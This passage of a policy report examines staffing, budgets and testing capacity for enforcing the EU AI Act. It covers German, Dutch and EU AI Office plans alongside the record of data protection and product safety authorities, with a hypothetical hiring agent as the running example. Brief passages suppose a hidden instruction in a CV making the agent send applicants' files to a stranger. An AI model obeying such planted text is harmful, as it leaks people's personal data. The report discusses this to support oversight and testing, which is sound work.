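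Elsewhere in the same bill, the government writes that market surveillance must have tools such as test software or test laboratories to check whether products comply, and it mentions anonymous test purchases. So the ministry that drafted the bill knew that inspectors need to test, but it did not estimate the cost of a laboratory or a test environment for AI agents. The agency could still buy test software out of its general IT money, since that spending is only loosely described.

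The bill does fund equipment for analysing AI, but at a different agency. The Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector (ZITiS) would get eight posts and €850,000 for powerful workstations and specialised analysis tools. Its new unit would advise the police and other security bodies on AI systems and support their trials. The Bundesnetzagentur may call on the unit as an outside expert, but work on a complaint about recruitment software, for example, would have to compete with the unit's main work.

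Other German bodies would share the supervision:

- The Federal Office for Information Security would get 13 posts, partly to write expert reports for the other authorities.
- The financial supervisor, BaFin, estimated working time equal to nearly 20 posts. It expects to analyse documents, carry out inspections, demand information and investigate breaches.
- The federal anti-discrimination office would need the equivalent of 2.5 posts to cooperate with the AI authorities.
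- The sixteen federal states would need about 170 posts for market surveillance, at the same number of hours per post, and €13.2 million a year in material costs.

The states' estimate is far larger than the federal one, and it includes money for technical equipment. But most of those inspectors would check physical products that contain AI, such as machines and medical devices. They would see the hiring agent only if a state ministry or another state public body used it. The estimate is also extrapolated from states that carry out 76.5 percent of state-level market surveillance.

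All these figures are rough estimates. The agencies found it hard to estimate their workload because they had no comparable task to start from, and the government expects to adjust the numbers later. The government estimated the total cost to federal and state administration at about €49 million a year.

### What parliament's committees added

In June 2026 the budget committee reported on an amended version of the bill. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026) records two more specialist posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, bringing the number to 35.2. It also records additional one-off material costs of €4 million, spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, and €200,000 a year in running costs.

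The committee does not itemise the €4 million. It says the enlarged budget is for IT, the sandbox and a link to the EU database, the same general purposes the government had given for the original budget. The lead committee's report of the same day, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), does not explain the amount either. Its entry under costs reads "Wurden nicht erörtert" (not discussed).

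That report does list the tasks the lead committee added. The Bundesnetzagentur is to keep a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, set up a committee of federal and state authorities, and offer training and inspection advice. The register is the most likely reason for the extra money, because it needs a secure IT system that the original bill had not included. The inspection advice is the task closest to testing. It would give other authorities non-binding guidance on how to check AI systems, and if the agency had a good test method, it could share it this way.

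The committee rejected a resolution from the Greens that called for enough posts, filled promptly, and a research budget for the competence centre. The far-right AfD objected to the 43 posts and €49 million as a bureaucratic burden. The committee added two evaluations to the bill, the first within 18 months of the law taking effect and the second within three years. For the second, the government must ask the authorities whether their financial, technical and human resources are sufficient.

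### The staff already in place

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur had 34.18 full-time equivalents working on the Digital Services Act and the AI Act on 1 January 2026, according to the government's written answer to the AfD, the Bundestag's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026). That combined figure is not the number of AI inspectors. It was about 1 percent of the agency's 3,033 full-time equivalents.

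The 34.18 figure is unrelated to the 33.2 posts in the bill, although the two are very close. It counts people in existing jobs, most of whom probably worked on the Digital Services Act, because parliament had not yet given the agency its tasks under the AI Act. The government listed the backgrounds of the Digital Services Act staff, who include lawyers, economists, IT specialists and social scientists, but could not yet say who would do the AI Act work or what qualifications they would have. This was in February 2026, six months after Germany's first report under Article 70 was due.

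### From eight authorities to two thousand

Germany had estimates, while other governments were still deciding who would do the job. Published counts of AI Act authorities differ widely because they don't all include the same things.

The lowest count is the eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. Each state needs only one, which is listed only after the state has notified the Commission. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) presents a database from the Irish research centre ADAPT that also draws on national laws and decrees. Some authorities in it did not yet appear on the Commission's portals, so the official list understates states' progress.

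The ADAPT database of September 2026 covers the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It lists 72 bodies, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. Others approve notified bodies or coordinate national supervision, and some do several of these jobs. The market surveillance authorities average fewer than 1.5 per country, which cannot include every product inspectorate, so the database seems to count mainly the leading authorities.

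CMS reaches about 2,000 by adding up the authorities on the Commission's lists for product law, including regional ones. Its examples are an occupational safety office in northern Finland, the Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate on Madeira. The lists span 38 product categories, including textile labels, crystal glass and tobacco. But Annex I of the AI Act refers to only 20 product laws, according to the German bill, so many of these authorities will never handle a high-risk AI system, and 2,000 is best read as an upper limit. The true number could be 200 or 1,000, but either is far more than the number of teams that could plausibly learn to test agents.

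Cabas Arráiz classes only Bulgaria and Iceland as having no defined structure, but not every other country had an authority with powers. The Netherlands, which the database classes as "centralised", had only a proposal in the spring.

### The Netherlands, Spain, Ireland and Luxembourg

The Dutch government proposes ten market surveillance authorities but would give most of the work to one of them, the data protection authority. The plan is set out in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), a letter to the lower house of parliament dated 20 April. The data protection authority would oversee nearly all the prohibited practices, the transparency duties and most of the Annex III fields. Of the other nine, five inspect products, two are financial supervisors, and two are senior legal officials who would oversee AI in the courts. Two of the five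 product inspectors would also cover critical infrastructure.

A complaint about the hiring agent would go to the data protection authority. The government gave it so many fields because otherwise several sectoral inspectorates would each have had to build up expertise in AI and market surveillance. The digital infrastructure inspectorate would be the national contact point, and it would work with the data protection authority to coordinate the other eight authorities.

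The letter contains no staffing figures. The ten authorities were still working out what the new tasks would cost and whether they could carry them out. The government left open whether they would get new money or have to take it from other work, and it could not submit the bill to parliament until the funding was complete. It accepted that the law would probably be late. Until the law takes effect, the authorities lack the formal task and the powers that come with it, even though the AI Act already binds companies directly. In the meantime, a Dutch applicant could complain about the agent under data protection law.

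Spain set up a new agency to supervise AI, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA). According to CMS, the Spanish draft law would make it responsible for the transparency duties, most of the prohibitions and the first five Annex III fields, which include hiring. A specialist agency can recruit for AI from the start, while a telecoms or data protection authority would have to make room for a new profession. But a new agency could still hire mostly lawyers, so AESIA's creation doesn't show that it can run agents.

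Ireland distributed enforcement among existing sectoral authorities, Cabas Arráiz reports. Luxembourg, with about 700,000 inhabitants, is in the centralised group, with its data protection commission as contact point. Article 70 makes no allowance for size, so Luxembourg's authorities need people who understand AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights just as Germany's do. Agents sold to German employers are usually on sale in Luxembourg too. A small state can hardly keep a specialist for every kind of agent, so it has the most to gain from relying on other countries' tests.

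### The AI Office

The AI Office supervises the model developers' own agents, so its staffing matters as much as any national authority's. Its published staffing figures, too, cover different groups of people.

About half a year before the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said the European Commission's AI Office had around 85 staff, about 30 of whom were implementing the AI Act. The Commission later counted more than 125, including administrative assistants, lawyers and economists as well as technology specialists. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the total had passed 140 by the time Commissioner Henna Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question. More than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly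 in cybersecurity.

In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a lower figure of 36 for the unit that was about to gain powers to evaluate the most advanced models. The difference between 36 and "over 40" may come from the date or from who counts as staff, but either way roughly a quarter of the office works on the technical evaluation of models. The other units support innovation, write guidance or handle compliance, so the total of 140 greatly overstates how many people could do any testing.

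AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts called on the Commission in an open letter to raise the number of AI Act officials from 36 to 160 by 2030. The Czech site treats the 36 as the people who regulate AI across the EU, and advises Czech companies that use AI in recruitment to prepare for when there are more officials. This confuses EU supervision with national supervision. A Czech company that sells a hiring agent built on another firm's model answers to a Czech authority, regardless of how many people the AI Office employs.

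The July 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office more work. According to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the office planned to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and manage a sandbox. That is about 50% more than the 35.2 specialist posts planned for the Bundesnetzagentur, but the new staff would have to cover agents from all the large model developers, in every member state. Evaluating whether a model could help with a cyberattack is also a different job from checking whether an agent treats job applicants fairly, so a larger safety unit would not automatically provide staff for fairness checks.

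### Finding people who can do it

An authority may be unable to fill the posts it has. The German government expected a shortage of AI specialists and cited it as a reason to concentrate supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur, rather than have several authorities compete for the same few people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the office's employees had left for the British government's AI institute within a year. It also reports funding of £100 million for the institute at its start and €46.5 million for the AI Office. Each departure is noticeable in a unit of about 40, but two are weak evidence of an exodus.

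Pay is part of the difficulty. The Bundestag bill estimates the cost of higher-service staff at €67.60 an hour, or about €108,000 a year. This is the cost to the state, so the employee's salary is lower. The rate depends on grade, so the estimate is the same for an engineer who can build a test environment as for a lawyer who reviews declarations of conformity. The pay may be competitive for the lawyer, but it is probably much less so for the engineer, who could also work for the companies that build agents.

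The grades also don't show what skills the staff have. Twenty-three posts in the higher service could mean 20 lawyers and three data scientists, or three lawyers and 20 data scientists, and only the second team could design a bias test and interpret the result. The qualifications listed in the job advertisements would be better evidence of skill than the number of posts.

Headcounts can also make an authority look weaker than it is. A team of five with a good contractor may test more than a team of thirty without one. The German government expects the competence centre to need outside experts, because its staff will often be generalists rather than specialists in particular areas of AI. It hopes the centre will need fewer of them as its staff learn. The bill also lets German authorities call on the EU's scientific panel, a pool of independent experts set up under the AI Act. The 33.2 posts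 include none of these outside experts, and would not include a laboratory shared by several authorities.

Even with contractors, someone inside the authority has to decide what to test, notice when a contractor's test is bad, and defend the result when the provider challenges it. Article 70 also requires permanently available expertise, which consultants alone could hardly provide.

### Whether a small team could be enough

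These numbers are arguably less alarming than they look. Authorities choose which products to check based on risks and complaints rather than checking every one, and the AI Office handles the agents of the large model developers for them. The German government also wants its authorities to use AI to automate their own processes where that is safe and worthwhile, and expects some savings in the medium term.

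Early demand on the Bundesnetzagentur has been modest. The AI help desk it opened in July 2025 had received about 90 enquiries by January 2026, according to the government's answer in the Bundestag. Companies and public authorities sent 55 of them, of which eleven were about training staff to use AI and only five were about high-risk systems. These were requests for advice, made before the high-risk duties applied, so they are a poor guide to how many complaints will come later, but they give no sign that the agency is about to be overwhelmed.

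A rough calculation also supports the case for a small team. The 17.8 market surveillance posts amount to about 28,500 working hours a year. Suppose a thorough test of one agent takes three people two months, or 800 hours. If the agency spent a quarter of its market surveillance time on such tests, it could complete about nine a year. Because other member states must normally accept a finding of non-compliance, nine good tests in Germany, and a few more elsewhere, could affect the whole EU market. An agent with many tools or an uncooperative provider could take far longer to test.

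The weakness of relying on complaints is that an authority will mostly see failures that are visible from outside. A rejected job applicant doesn't know that the agent searched the web more thoroughly for other candidates. If a hidden instruction in one CV makes the agent send personal files to a stranger, there may be no complaint because nobody noticed. To find such failures, the authority has to choose agents to test without waiting for a complaint, and that requires staff time that complaints haven't already used up.

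A small team also has to do much of its work before its first case. It needs a test environment, invented applicants, a way to record runs and a method for judging them, and these cost nearly the same for one test a year as for nine. If only three people know how the set-up works and one leaves for a better-paid job, the authority loses a third of its testing capacity, while its published headcount falls by one.

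## The enforcement record of data protection authorities

The EU has given existing national bodies a broad technical job before. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made data protection authorities responsible for how companies and public bodies use personal data, whatever the technology. Many of these authorities had already enforced a 1995 directive. Some, including Luxembourg's, will also enforce the AI Act, as will the Dutch authority if the Netherlands' plan becomes law.

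The GDPR already applies to the hiring agent, so a rejected applicant can complain to a data protection authority now, before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

### Seventy interviews

*GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives the most detailed inside view of these authorities. The agency's researchers held 70 interviews at the authorities of all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, they spoke separately to the head, an official in charge of international cooperation, and an official in charge of complaints, investigations or sanctions.

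An overwhelming majority of interviewees said their authority lacked the money, staff and equipment to do everything the GDPR requires. Interviewees considered staffing sufficient in only six member states. Most said their authority had handled almost no cases involving new technologies such as AI, and most felt unprepared for them.

Officials have an obvious reason to say they need more money, and FRA did not check their statements. But some evidence from outside the authorities supports them. A 2021 staff audit by Lithuania's justice ministry found that the country's authority would need twice as many people. At two other authorities, managers thought resources were sufficient, while their own legal officers said they could not start certain investigations. The interviews ended in mid-2023, so the authorities have since had more than three years to learn about AI.

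Most interviewees thought the GDPR's investigative powers were adequate. An authority can demand any information it needs, carry out audits, enter premises and get access to the equipment that processes the data. But most officials said their main problem in using these powers was poor cooperation by the organisations under investigation, and some described late or unhelpful answers. An authority without the means to audit a system has to rely on what the organisation tells it. One official said that inspectors who copied a company's server would not know how to get into it, though the police would.

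Some officials also wanted the power to search or make purchases under a cover identity. Market surveillance authorities already have this power, so a data protection authority that takes on that role under the AI Act could use it to test the hiring agent, which its national data protection law may not allow.

### Counting the technologists

About two years after the GDPR took effect, the browser company Brave counted the technical specialists at Europe's data protection authorities. Only five of the 28 had more than ten people examining the tech industry, according to ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse*. Britain's authority assigned about 20 of its 680 staff (3 percent) to technology privacy. Brave was campaigning for stronger enforcement, and its count is more than six years old, so it is best read as a record of the authorities' early staffing.

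The European Commission found in its first evaluation of the GDPR, in 2020, that authorities' staff had risen by 42 percent and their budgets by 49 percent across the European Economic Area. But in 2023, according to FRA, 20 authorities still considered their funding insufficient and 23 said they were short of staff.

The interviews suggest that technical posts were especially hard to fill. In almost ten member states, interviewees said they had too few IT experts, and one authority had just two. Several authorities had to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. In at least eight authorities, interviewees said that IT specialists left for better-paid private-sector jobs once the authority had trained them.

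Seven authorities found it useful to outsource some of their work. Malta's authority hires outside help for cases that need intensive forensic analysis, and Ireland's has a framework contract with an outside company to fill gaps in its IT skills. Poland's authority set up a department for new technologies that writes opinions for its other departments. These arrangements let an authority take on a technical case without a large permanent team, although some interviewees warned that outsourcing can't last without adequate funding.

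Authorities also share tools and experts through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where they coordinate their work. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a website auditing tool that helps officials analyse whether a site complies with the law by visiting it. A version released in September 2025 lets colleagues share their audits. One tool can serve many authorities because officials check websites for the same few things, such as which cookies they set. A shared tool for agents would be harder to build, because testing a hiring agent requires different tasks, accounts and data from testing an accounting agent.

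The board's help with AI has been more modest. In October 2025 it held a training event on AI and AI auditing for 50 participants from 24 countries. It has also commissioned expert reports, including one on methods and tools for measuring bias. The expert finished that report in March 2024, but the board did not publish it until January 2025, and AI systems can change a great deal in ten months.

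The board is itself small. In 2025 it had a budget of €8.8 million and 47 staff, including people at its sister body who support it. The head of its secretariat, Isabelle Vereecken, said staffing no longer matched its needs, even though it had secured an increase for 2026.

### Complaints come first

Under the GDPR, authorities must deal with every complaint they receive, including the many about a neighbour's security camera. They therefore tend to handle complaints first and use whatever time remains for investigations they start themselves. An official at one authority told FRA that complaints had risen by 80 percent in two years and would probably exceed 20,000 that year.

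The Dutch authority, one of the better known, shows the same pattern. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), it handled more than 7,500 complaints and processed almost 40,000 data breach notifications in 2024. It also reported that people had to wait too long for an answer, that it could do too few investigations on its own initiative, and that it had too little capacity to supervise algorithms and AI. The Dutch government wants to give this authority most of the work under the AI Act.

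The workload of data protection authorities keeps growing. Authorities across Europe received an average of 443 breach notifications a day in 2025, 22 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the law firm DLA Piper in Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*. AI may add to this workload. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, almost five times as many as in 2024. The supervisor linked the rise to the growing use of automated and AI-based tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Most of the complaints were inadmissible, but staff still had to read them.

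Better organisation can shorten delays. Denmark's authority mapped its internal procedures and removed unnecessary steps, and its case processing time fell from between two and four years in 2015 to less than one year in 2022. It used some of the time saved for advice and other preventive work.

Investigations without a complaint matter because much data processing is invisible to the people it affects. One official told FRA, "People can't complain about that because they don't know at all." A job applicant whom an agent has ranked unfairly is in the same position, since she sees only a rejection and has no more reason to suspect the software than the recruiter.

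### Cases that cross borders

If a company operates in several EU countries, one authority leads the case under an arrangement called the one-stop shop. This is usually the authority in the country where the company has its main European office. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they raise objections that the lead authority does not accept, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision.

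The authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025, started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and issued 572 final decisions. Mondaq reports 350 cases and 982 procedures for 2024. Many of the decisions will belong to procedures started in earlier years, so dividing 572 by 1,299 would not give a success rate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year in a row, and presents this as progress in building consensus. It shows that fewer disputes reached the last stage, but not that cases moved faster.

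Large cases can take years. Ireland's authority took three years and seven months, from September 2021 to April 2025, to complete its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China. Other cases in the board's selection for 2025 were quicker. Denmark's authority took nine months to decide whether the public broadcaster asked for too much information when people created an account, and Austria's took 16 months on a case about Microsoft's software for schools. The board chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't give a reliable average.

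Authorities could share the work by investigating together, but FRA counts only five formal joint operations between 2018 and 2023. Interviewees explained that national procedures differ so much that even the first steps can fail. Some countries accept complaints by email, for example, while others require a handwritten or electronic signature. Many countries do not let foreign officials take part in an inspection. An authority with seven investigators also has little reason to lend two of them to a neighbour.

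Informal cooperation has worked better. Four authorities formed a working group on the clothing marketplace Vinted, which gave the lead authority, Lithuania's, considerable extra staff. When Italy's authority banned ChatGPT for breaching the GDPR, other authorities considered doing the same. They set up a task force to take a similar approach and opened preliminary investigations of OpenAI without waiting for complaints. In 2025 the board extended the task force's remit to all generative AI. The task force exchanges information about investigations of companies without an office in the EU, so it coordinates its members' work but does not test systems for them.

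In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on procedure to deal with some of these obstacles. It is based on a 2023 Commission proposal to harmonise how authorities handle cross-border cases. Some national laws don't let an authority widen an investigation once it has begun, so an inspector who starts with a complaint about missing information and then finds a security hole may have to open a second case. The proposal dealt with the scope of investigations and would also have let authorities settle some complaints amicably. The Dutch authority expected the new rules to speed up the handling of complaints against multinationals, and the board spent part of 2025 planning how to apply them.

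If the regulation works, authorities will lose less time to procedural disputes. But it will not provide them with engineers, and technical cases are also delayed by the work of finding out what a system does.

Under the one-stop shop, a slow authority in the provider's home country can hold up the others. The AI Act avoids this by letting any national authority investigate a hiring agent on sale in its country and normally requiring the others to accept its finding of a breach. But if only the AI Office supervises an agent's provider, a backlog there would delay cases for all 27 member states.

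### Two thousand fines

Authorities in 30 European countries imposed 2,161 fines in 2025, worth about €1.16 billion, according to the EDPB's country figures. The EDPB's text gives a slightly lower total of €1.146 billion. Most of the money came from very few decisions.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average per fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
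| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €865 |

Ireland and France account for 88 percent of the total, and the TikTok decision alone for 46 percent. Even the German average is raised by one large case, in which the federal authority fined a telecoms company €45 million in two parts. Neither column measures technical ability well. Slovakia's 542 small fines may have required little investigation, while the Dutch authority, which issued only four, often prefers conversations and guidance.

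According to Digital Watch, authorities have imposed a total of €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018. The amount they have collected can be much lower because companies appeal. Courts also sometimes raise fines. In a case that ran from 2018 to 2025, a Danish court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300, and a higher court raised the fine to about €200,700 because it counted the whole corporate group's turnover. The board's table for 2025 still lists only €13,300 for Denmark.

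Appeals take up staff and money for years. The board was a party in 15 cases before the EU courts in 2025. WhatsApp challenged a decision the board made in 2021, and an appeal over whether the company could bring the case ended only in February 2026.

The Dutch authority argued in a case about the national tennis association that a commercial interest alone could not be a "legitimate interest", one of the grounds on which the GDPR lets organisations use personal data. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it could be. Dral, a member of the governing VVD party, complained in the vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), the record of a debate in the Dutch parliament's digital affairs committee, that the authority had held to its reading for five years although lawyers had expected the outcome. That dispute was about how to interpret the law, but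 in a case about an agent's behaviour the company could also dispute the test method, so an authority would need technical witnesses as well as lawyers.

### How authorities have decided cases about automated systems

Hamburg's data protection authority had a case in 2025 that resembles that of the hiring agent. A financial company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit ratings, without human involvement. When the customers asked why, the company did not explain the decisions properly. About a year after the case began, the authority fined the company €492,000 for violating the customers' rights in automated decisions.

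The authority could establish the failure to explain from the customers' requests and the company's replies, so it would not have needed to test the software, and the board's summary mentions no test. It also didn't have to decide whether the software assessed credit risk well. This was a partial success for the customers, since an explanation may help them challenge a rejection but doesn't show whether the system treats other people the same way.

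The Irish authority's investigation of facial matching by the country's Department of Social Protection took almost four years, from July 2021 to June 2025. The department had created biometric templates (numerical descriptions of people's faces) and used software to compare them. The authority reprimanded the department, fined it €550,000 and ordered it to stop this processing within nine months unless it could identify a lawful basis. Deciding whether the law allows a department to hold such data requires documents and legal argument. A test could have shown whether the software misidentifies people in some groups more often than in others, but even perfectly accurate software would have needed a lawful basis.

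A Croatian case comes closer to a finding about behaviour. In December 2025 the authority fined a bank €1.5 million because a program in its mobile app had scanned the phones of 433,922 people and sent lists of their installed apps to a central database. Inspectors could discover this by monitoring what a phone sends or by checking the bank's database, and the board's summary does not record which method they used. Either would work because the program did much the same thing on every phone. One observation of a hiring agent would be much weaker evidence, since the agent may treat the same CV differently the next time.

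Investigators can also look for bias in past records, without running the system. The Dutch authority found that DUO, the agency that pays student grants, looked for fraud in a discriminatory way. An agency of this kind keeps records of whom it checked and what it found. Investigators could use an employer's past rankings in the same way to look for bias in the hiring agent. But an employer with two hundred applicants has far fewer records than a national agency, and the applicants differ in many ways besides their names. Old records also wouldn't show how the agent responds to hidden instructions if no applicant had tried one.

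### Results without running the system

Data protection authorities have often changed what companies do without testing anything in depth, so their record is better than the complaints about staffing suggest. One official told FRA that the authority usually dealt with lower-ranking IT staff before the GDPR but now meets directors and lawyers. Larger sanctions got the attention of these more senior people, who could order changes.

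The Dutch authority gives the example of large platforms, including Meta, that offered users a choice between paying money and handing over their personal data. The authority and its Norwegian and German counterparts asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion. The board concluded that large platforms should not offer only those two options, and that a version with non-personalised advertising would be acceptable. According to *Jaarverslag 2024*, the opinion led Meta and others to change access to their platforms. This is the authority's account of its own success, and Meta had other legal disputes over advertising at the time, so the opinion may not have been the only cause. Still, anyone could check the result by opening an account and seeing which options were offered.

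In the DUO case, the education minister took steps to compensate for the harm and change how the agency looked for fraud before the authority had finished its investigation, partly on the basis of its interim findings. The authority also held more than 2,000 conversations in 2024 to encourage compliance, mediate or explain the rules. A phone call can solve a problem in a day if the organisation didn't know the law and is willing to follow it.

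Some authorities have also learned about AI by working with the people who build it. An official described a supervised trial scheme in which staff sat with data scientists and studied how an algorithm worked. The staff came to understand federated learning, a way of training a model without collecting all the data in one place. They would not have learned this from a company's written answers, but the scheme depended on a developer choosing to take part.

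Softer methods work less well when the other party can't be reached or won't cooperate. In October 2024 the Dutch organisation Offlimits asked the authority to act on AI-generated sexual deepfakes. Three months later the authority replied that it was considering how to use its time and resources effectively on the wider problem, and hoped to say more within three months. Dral told the committee in March 2025 that the website in question had finally gone offline, but that it had taken too long. The site had about 17 million visitors a month, so the authority did not need a sophisticated test to discover the harm.

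### Applying this to the hiring agent

A data protection authority could settle several questions about the hiring agent with its usual methods. It could ask the employer whether applicants knew that software would search for them online, what the legal ground for the search was, and how long the employer keeps the results, then compare the answers with contracts, privacy notices and emails. As in Hamburg, it could also check whether a rejected applicant received a proper explanation. These questions are mostly about whether the employer may use the data and what it told people, and the authorities have years of practice with them.

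Data protection law also covers some of the agent's failures, because it requires organisations to keep personal data secure. Authorities fine those that don't. Part of the German telecoms fine was for weaknesses in how the company identified customers, which let strangers access other people's electronic SIM profiles. If a hidden instruction made the hiring agent send applicants' files to an outsider, an authority could treat that as a security failure too. If the company noticed the leak, it might report it itself, as organisations do hundreds of times a day.

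An authority would find it harder to establish with these methods whether the agent marks down foreign names. The employer may not know, and the provider may never have tested for it. The authority could obtain all their documents and still lack the answer, unless there were enough past rankings to analyse. Without those, it would have to submit matched CVs many times, and most of the officials in the FRA study had neither the staff nor the experience to do this.

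A market surveillance authority can set priorities by risk and is freer than a data protection authority to choose what it investigates. That freedom may matter less in the Netherlands, where the government plans to give one body both jobs. The law would oblige that body to deal with GDPR complaints, so a rise in complaints could draw its AI staff away from testing unless it protects their time.

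Orders are also harder to enforce against an agent. The Irish authority ordered TikTok to suspend its data transfers to China. An examination of the company's systems can show whether data still flows there, and the answer should stay fairly stable. Checking compliance with an order to stop disadvantaging applicants with foreign names would require new tests after the provider's fix, and probably more each time the provider changed the model.

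## The enforcement record of product safety agencies

Data protection authorities mostly judge companies by their records and explanations. Product safety inspectors also read files, but they buy products too and pay others to test them by overheating, dropping or burning them. Many of the bodies that will oversee AI under the AI Act come from product safety, so their enforcement record is the best available guide to how a generalist authority carries out tests.

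### From the shop to the laboratory

An authority usually starts a testing campaign by choosing a type of product that accident reports, complaints or earlier failures have made it suspicious of. Inspectors buy samples in shops and online and send them to an accredited laboratory, one whose competence a national accreditation body has checked. The laboratory runs the tests in a published standard and reports which samples failed. The authority then judges how dangerous each failure is, hears the seller's response, and orders a correction, a withdrawal from sale or a recall from customers.

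The European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026) reports on an EU-funded campaign in which authorities in 13 countries bought 35 barbecues, 23 camping cookers and 16 gas stoves. An independent accredited laboratory tested all 74, and 54 (73 percent) failed. Of these, 23 lacked the required documents or markings, and 31 performed badly, for example by becoming unsafe at high temperatures.

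The samples cost €170 each on average, or about €12,600 in total. The laboratory's bill, which the Commission did not publish with the results, was probably larger. But 13 countries shared one campaign, and none needed its own gas laboratory.

Most of the failures posed a low risk. By June 2026 the authorities had assessed 48 of the 54 failures and rated 37 of them low risk, five medium, four high and one serious, while one posed no risk. The 73 percent failure rate can't be applied to all gas appliances on sale, because inspectors tend to buy products they already suspect.

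An official could have found the 23 paperwork failures by looking at the box and the manual, but finding the other 31 required lighting the gas. A document check of the hiring agent would likewise miss faults that appear only when the agent runs.

Agencies can also use campaigns to check test methods. In another part of the same programme, laboratories compared two ways of measuring sun protection and found that a method without human volunteers was reliable, according to the European Commission's *EU moves to more ethical sunscreen testing* (2026). Nobody has settled how to test an agent for bias, so a first joint campaign on agents might be more useful for comparing methods than for catching offenders.

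### Borrowing a laboratory

Small authorities can test complicated products without owning the equipment. In Britain, local councils do much of the product inspection, and few could afford a laboratory. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *OPSS Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* (2025) explains that the national regulator therefore gives them free access to outside scientific and testing expertise. The same document reports that the scheme tested 583 products in the year to March 2025, and 464 of them (80 percent) failed.

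The EU planned something similar in Article 21 of its general regulation on product inspection. The Commission can designate public laboratories as "Union testing facilities" where laboratory capacity is short. These facilities test products on request, give technical advice and develop new methods of analysis.

Designations under the 2019 regulation have been slow. The first came in April 2023, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/733* (2023) covered radio equipment and toys. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1456* (2024) added ecodesign and energy labelling. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/526* (2025) added electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether devices interfere with one another.

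The newest is a Greek state laboratory for textiles, which *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1481* (2026) designated in July 2026. The European Commission had also invited applications for machinery, but this decision covers only textiles. Machinery is more relevant to the AI Act, because a robot arm with an AI safety component is a regulated product.

Union testing facilities are allowed to work only for market surveillance authorities, the Commission and other public bodies. They therefore have no manufacturers as customers, whereas a commercial laboratory may depend on manufacturers for most of its income and be reluctant to upset them.

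Article 84 of the AI Act, reproduced in *Union AI Testing Support Structures*, requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure" to perform the same tasks for AI and to advise market surveillance authorities that ask. A Luxembourg official with a complaint about the hiring agent could then send the agent away for testing, much as a colleague sends off a toy. But the first toy laboratory came almost four years after the general regulation, even though toys already had standards and people who knew how to test them.

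### How much inspectors check

Nobody has yet fully evaluated the general regulation. In *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Ashton (2026) notes that the Commission announced an evaluation for the last quarter of 2026, which is later than the date it had set for proposing a replacement. An earlier report by the European Commission (2025) concentrated on one article of the regulation and used data from 2021 to 2023. The evidence on how inspection works in practice therefore comes from several partial reviews.

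EU authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023, but the Commission still called market surveillance "insufficient", according to Ashton. For a population of about 450 million, that rate amounts to roughly 46,000 checks a year across every kind of regulated product, and many of those checks probably involved no laboratory testing.

Customs officers checked 203 of every million imported items in 2022 but only 82 in 2024, because the number of parcels grew so fast. *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* (Pandiello, 2026) also reports that the Commission found wide differences between national authorities. In a joint operation from April to June 2025, inspectors checked toys and small electronics from four big online marketplaces and found that more than half broke the rules. Laboratories found 84 percent of the products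 they tested to be dangerous.

It is much harder to establish how many inspectors there are and what they can do. In *Mapping the funding gaps in the market surveillance and customs enforcement*, a study for the European Parliament, D'Angelo, Casolari and colleagues (2026) counted 178 market surveillance authorities across Italy, France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, but found no combined public figures on their funding. They wrote to the authorities to ask, and only a small minority answered.

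D'Angelo and colleagues conclude from legal texts and budget documents that the authorities differ significantly in expertise, staffing and capacity. EU law sets no minimum number of checks, so there is no agreed threshold for calling an authority underfunded. They also find that budgets tend to follow past spending, which makes it harder to fund new tasks such as inspecting AI agents.

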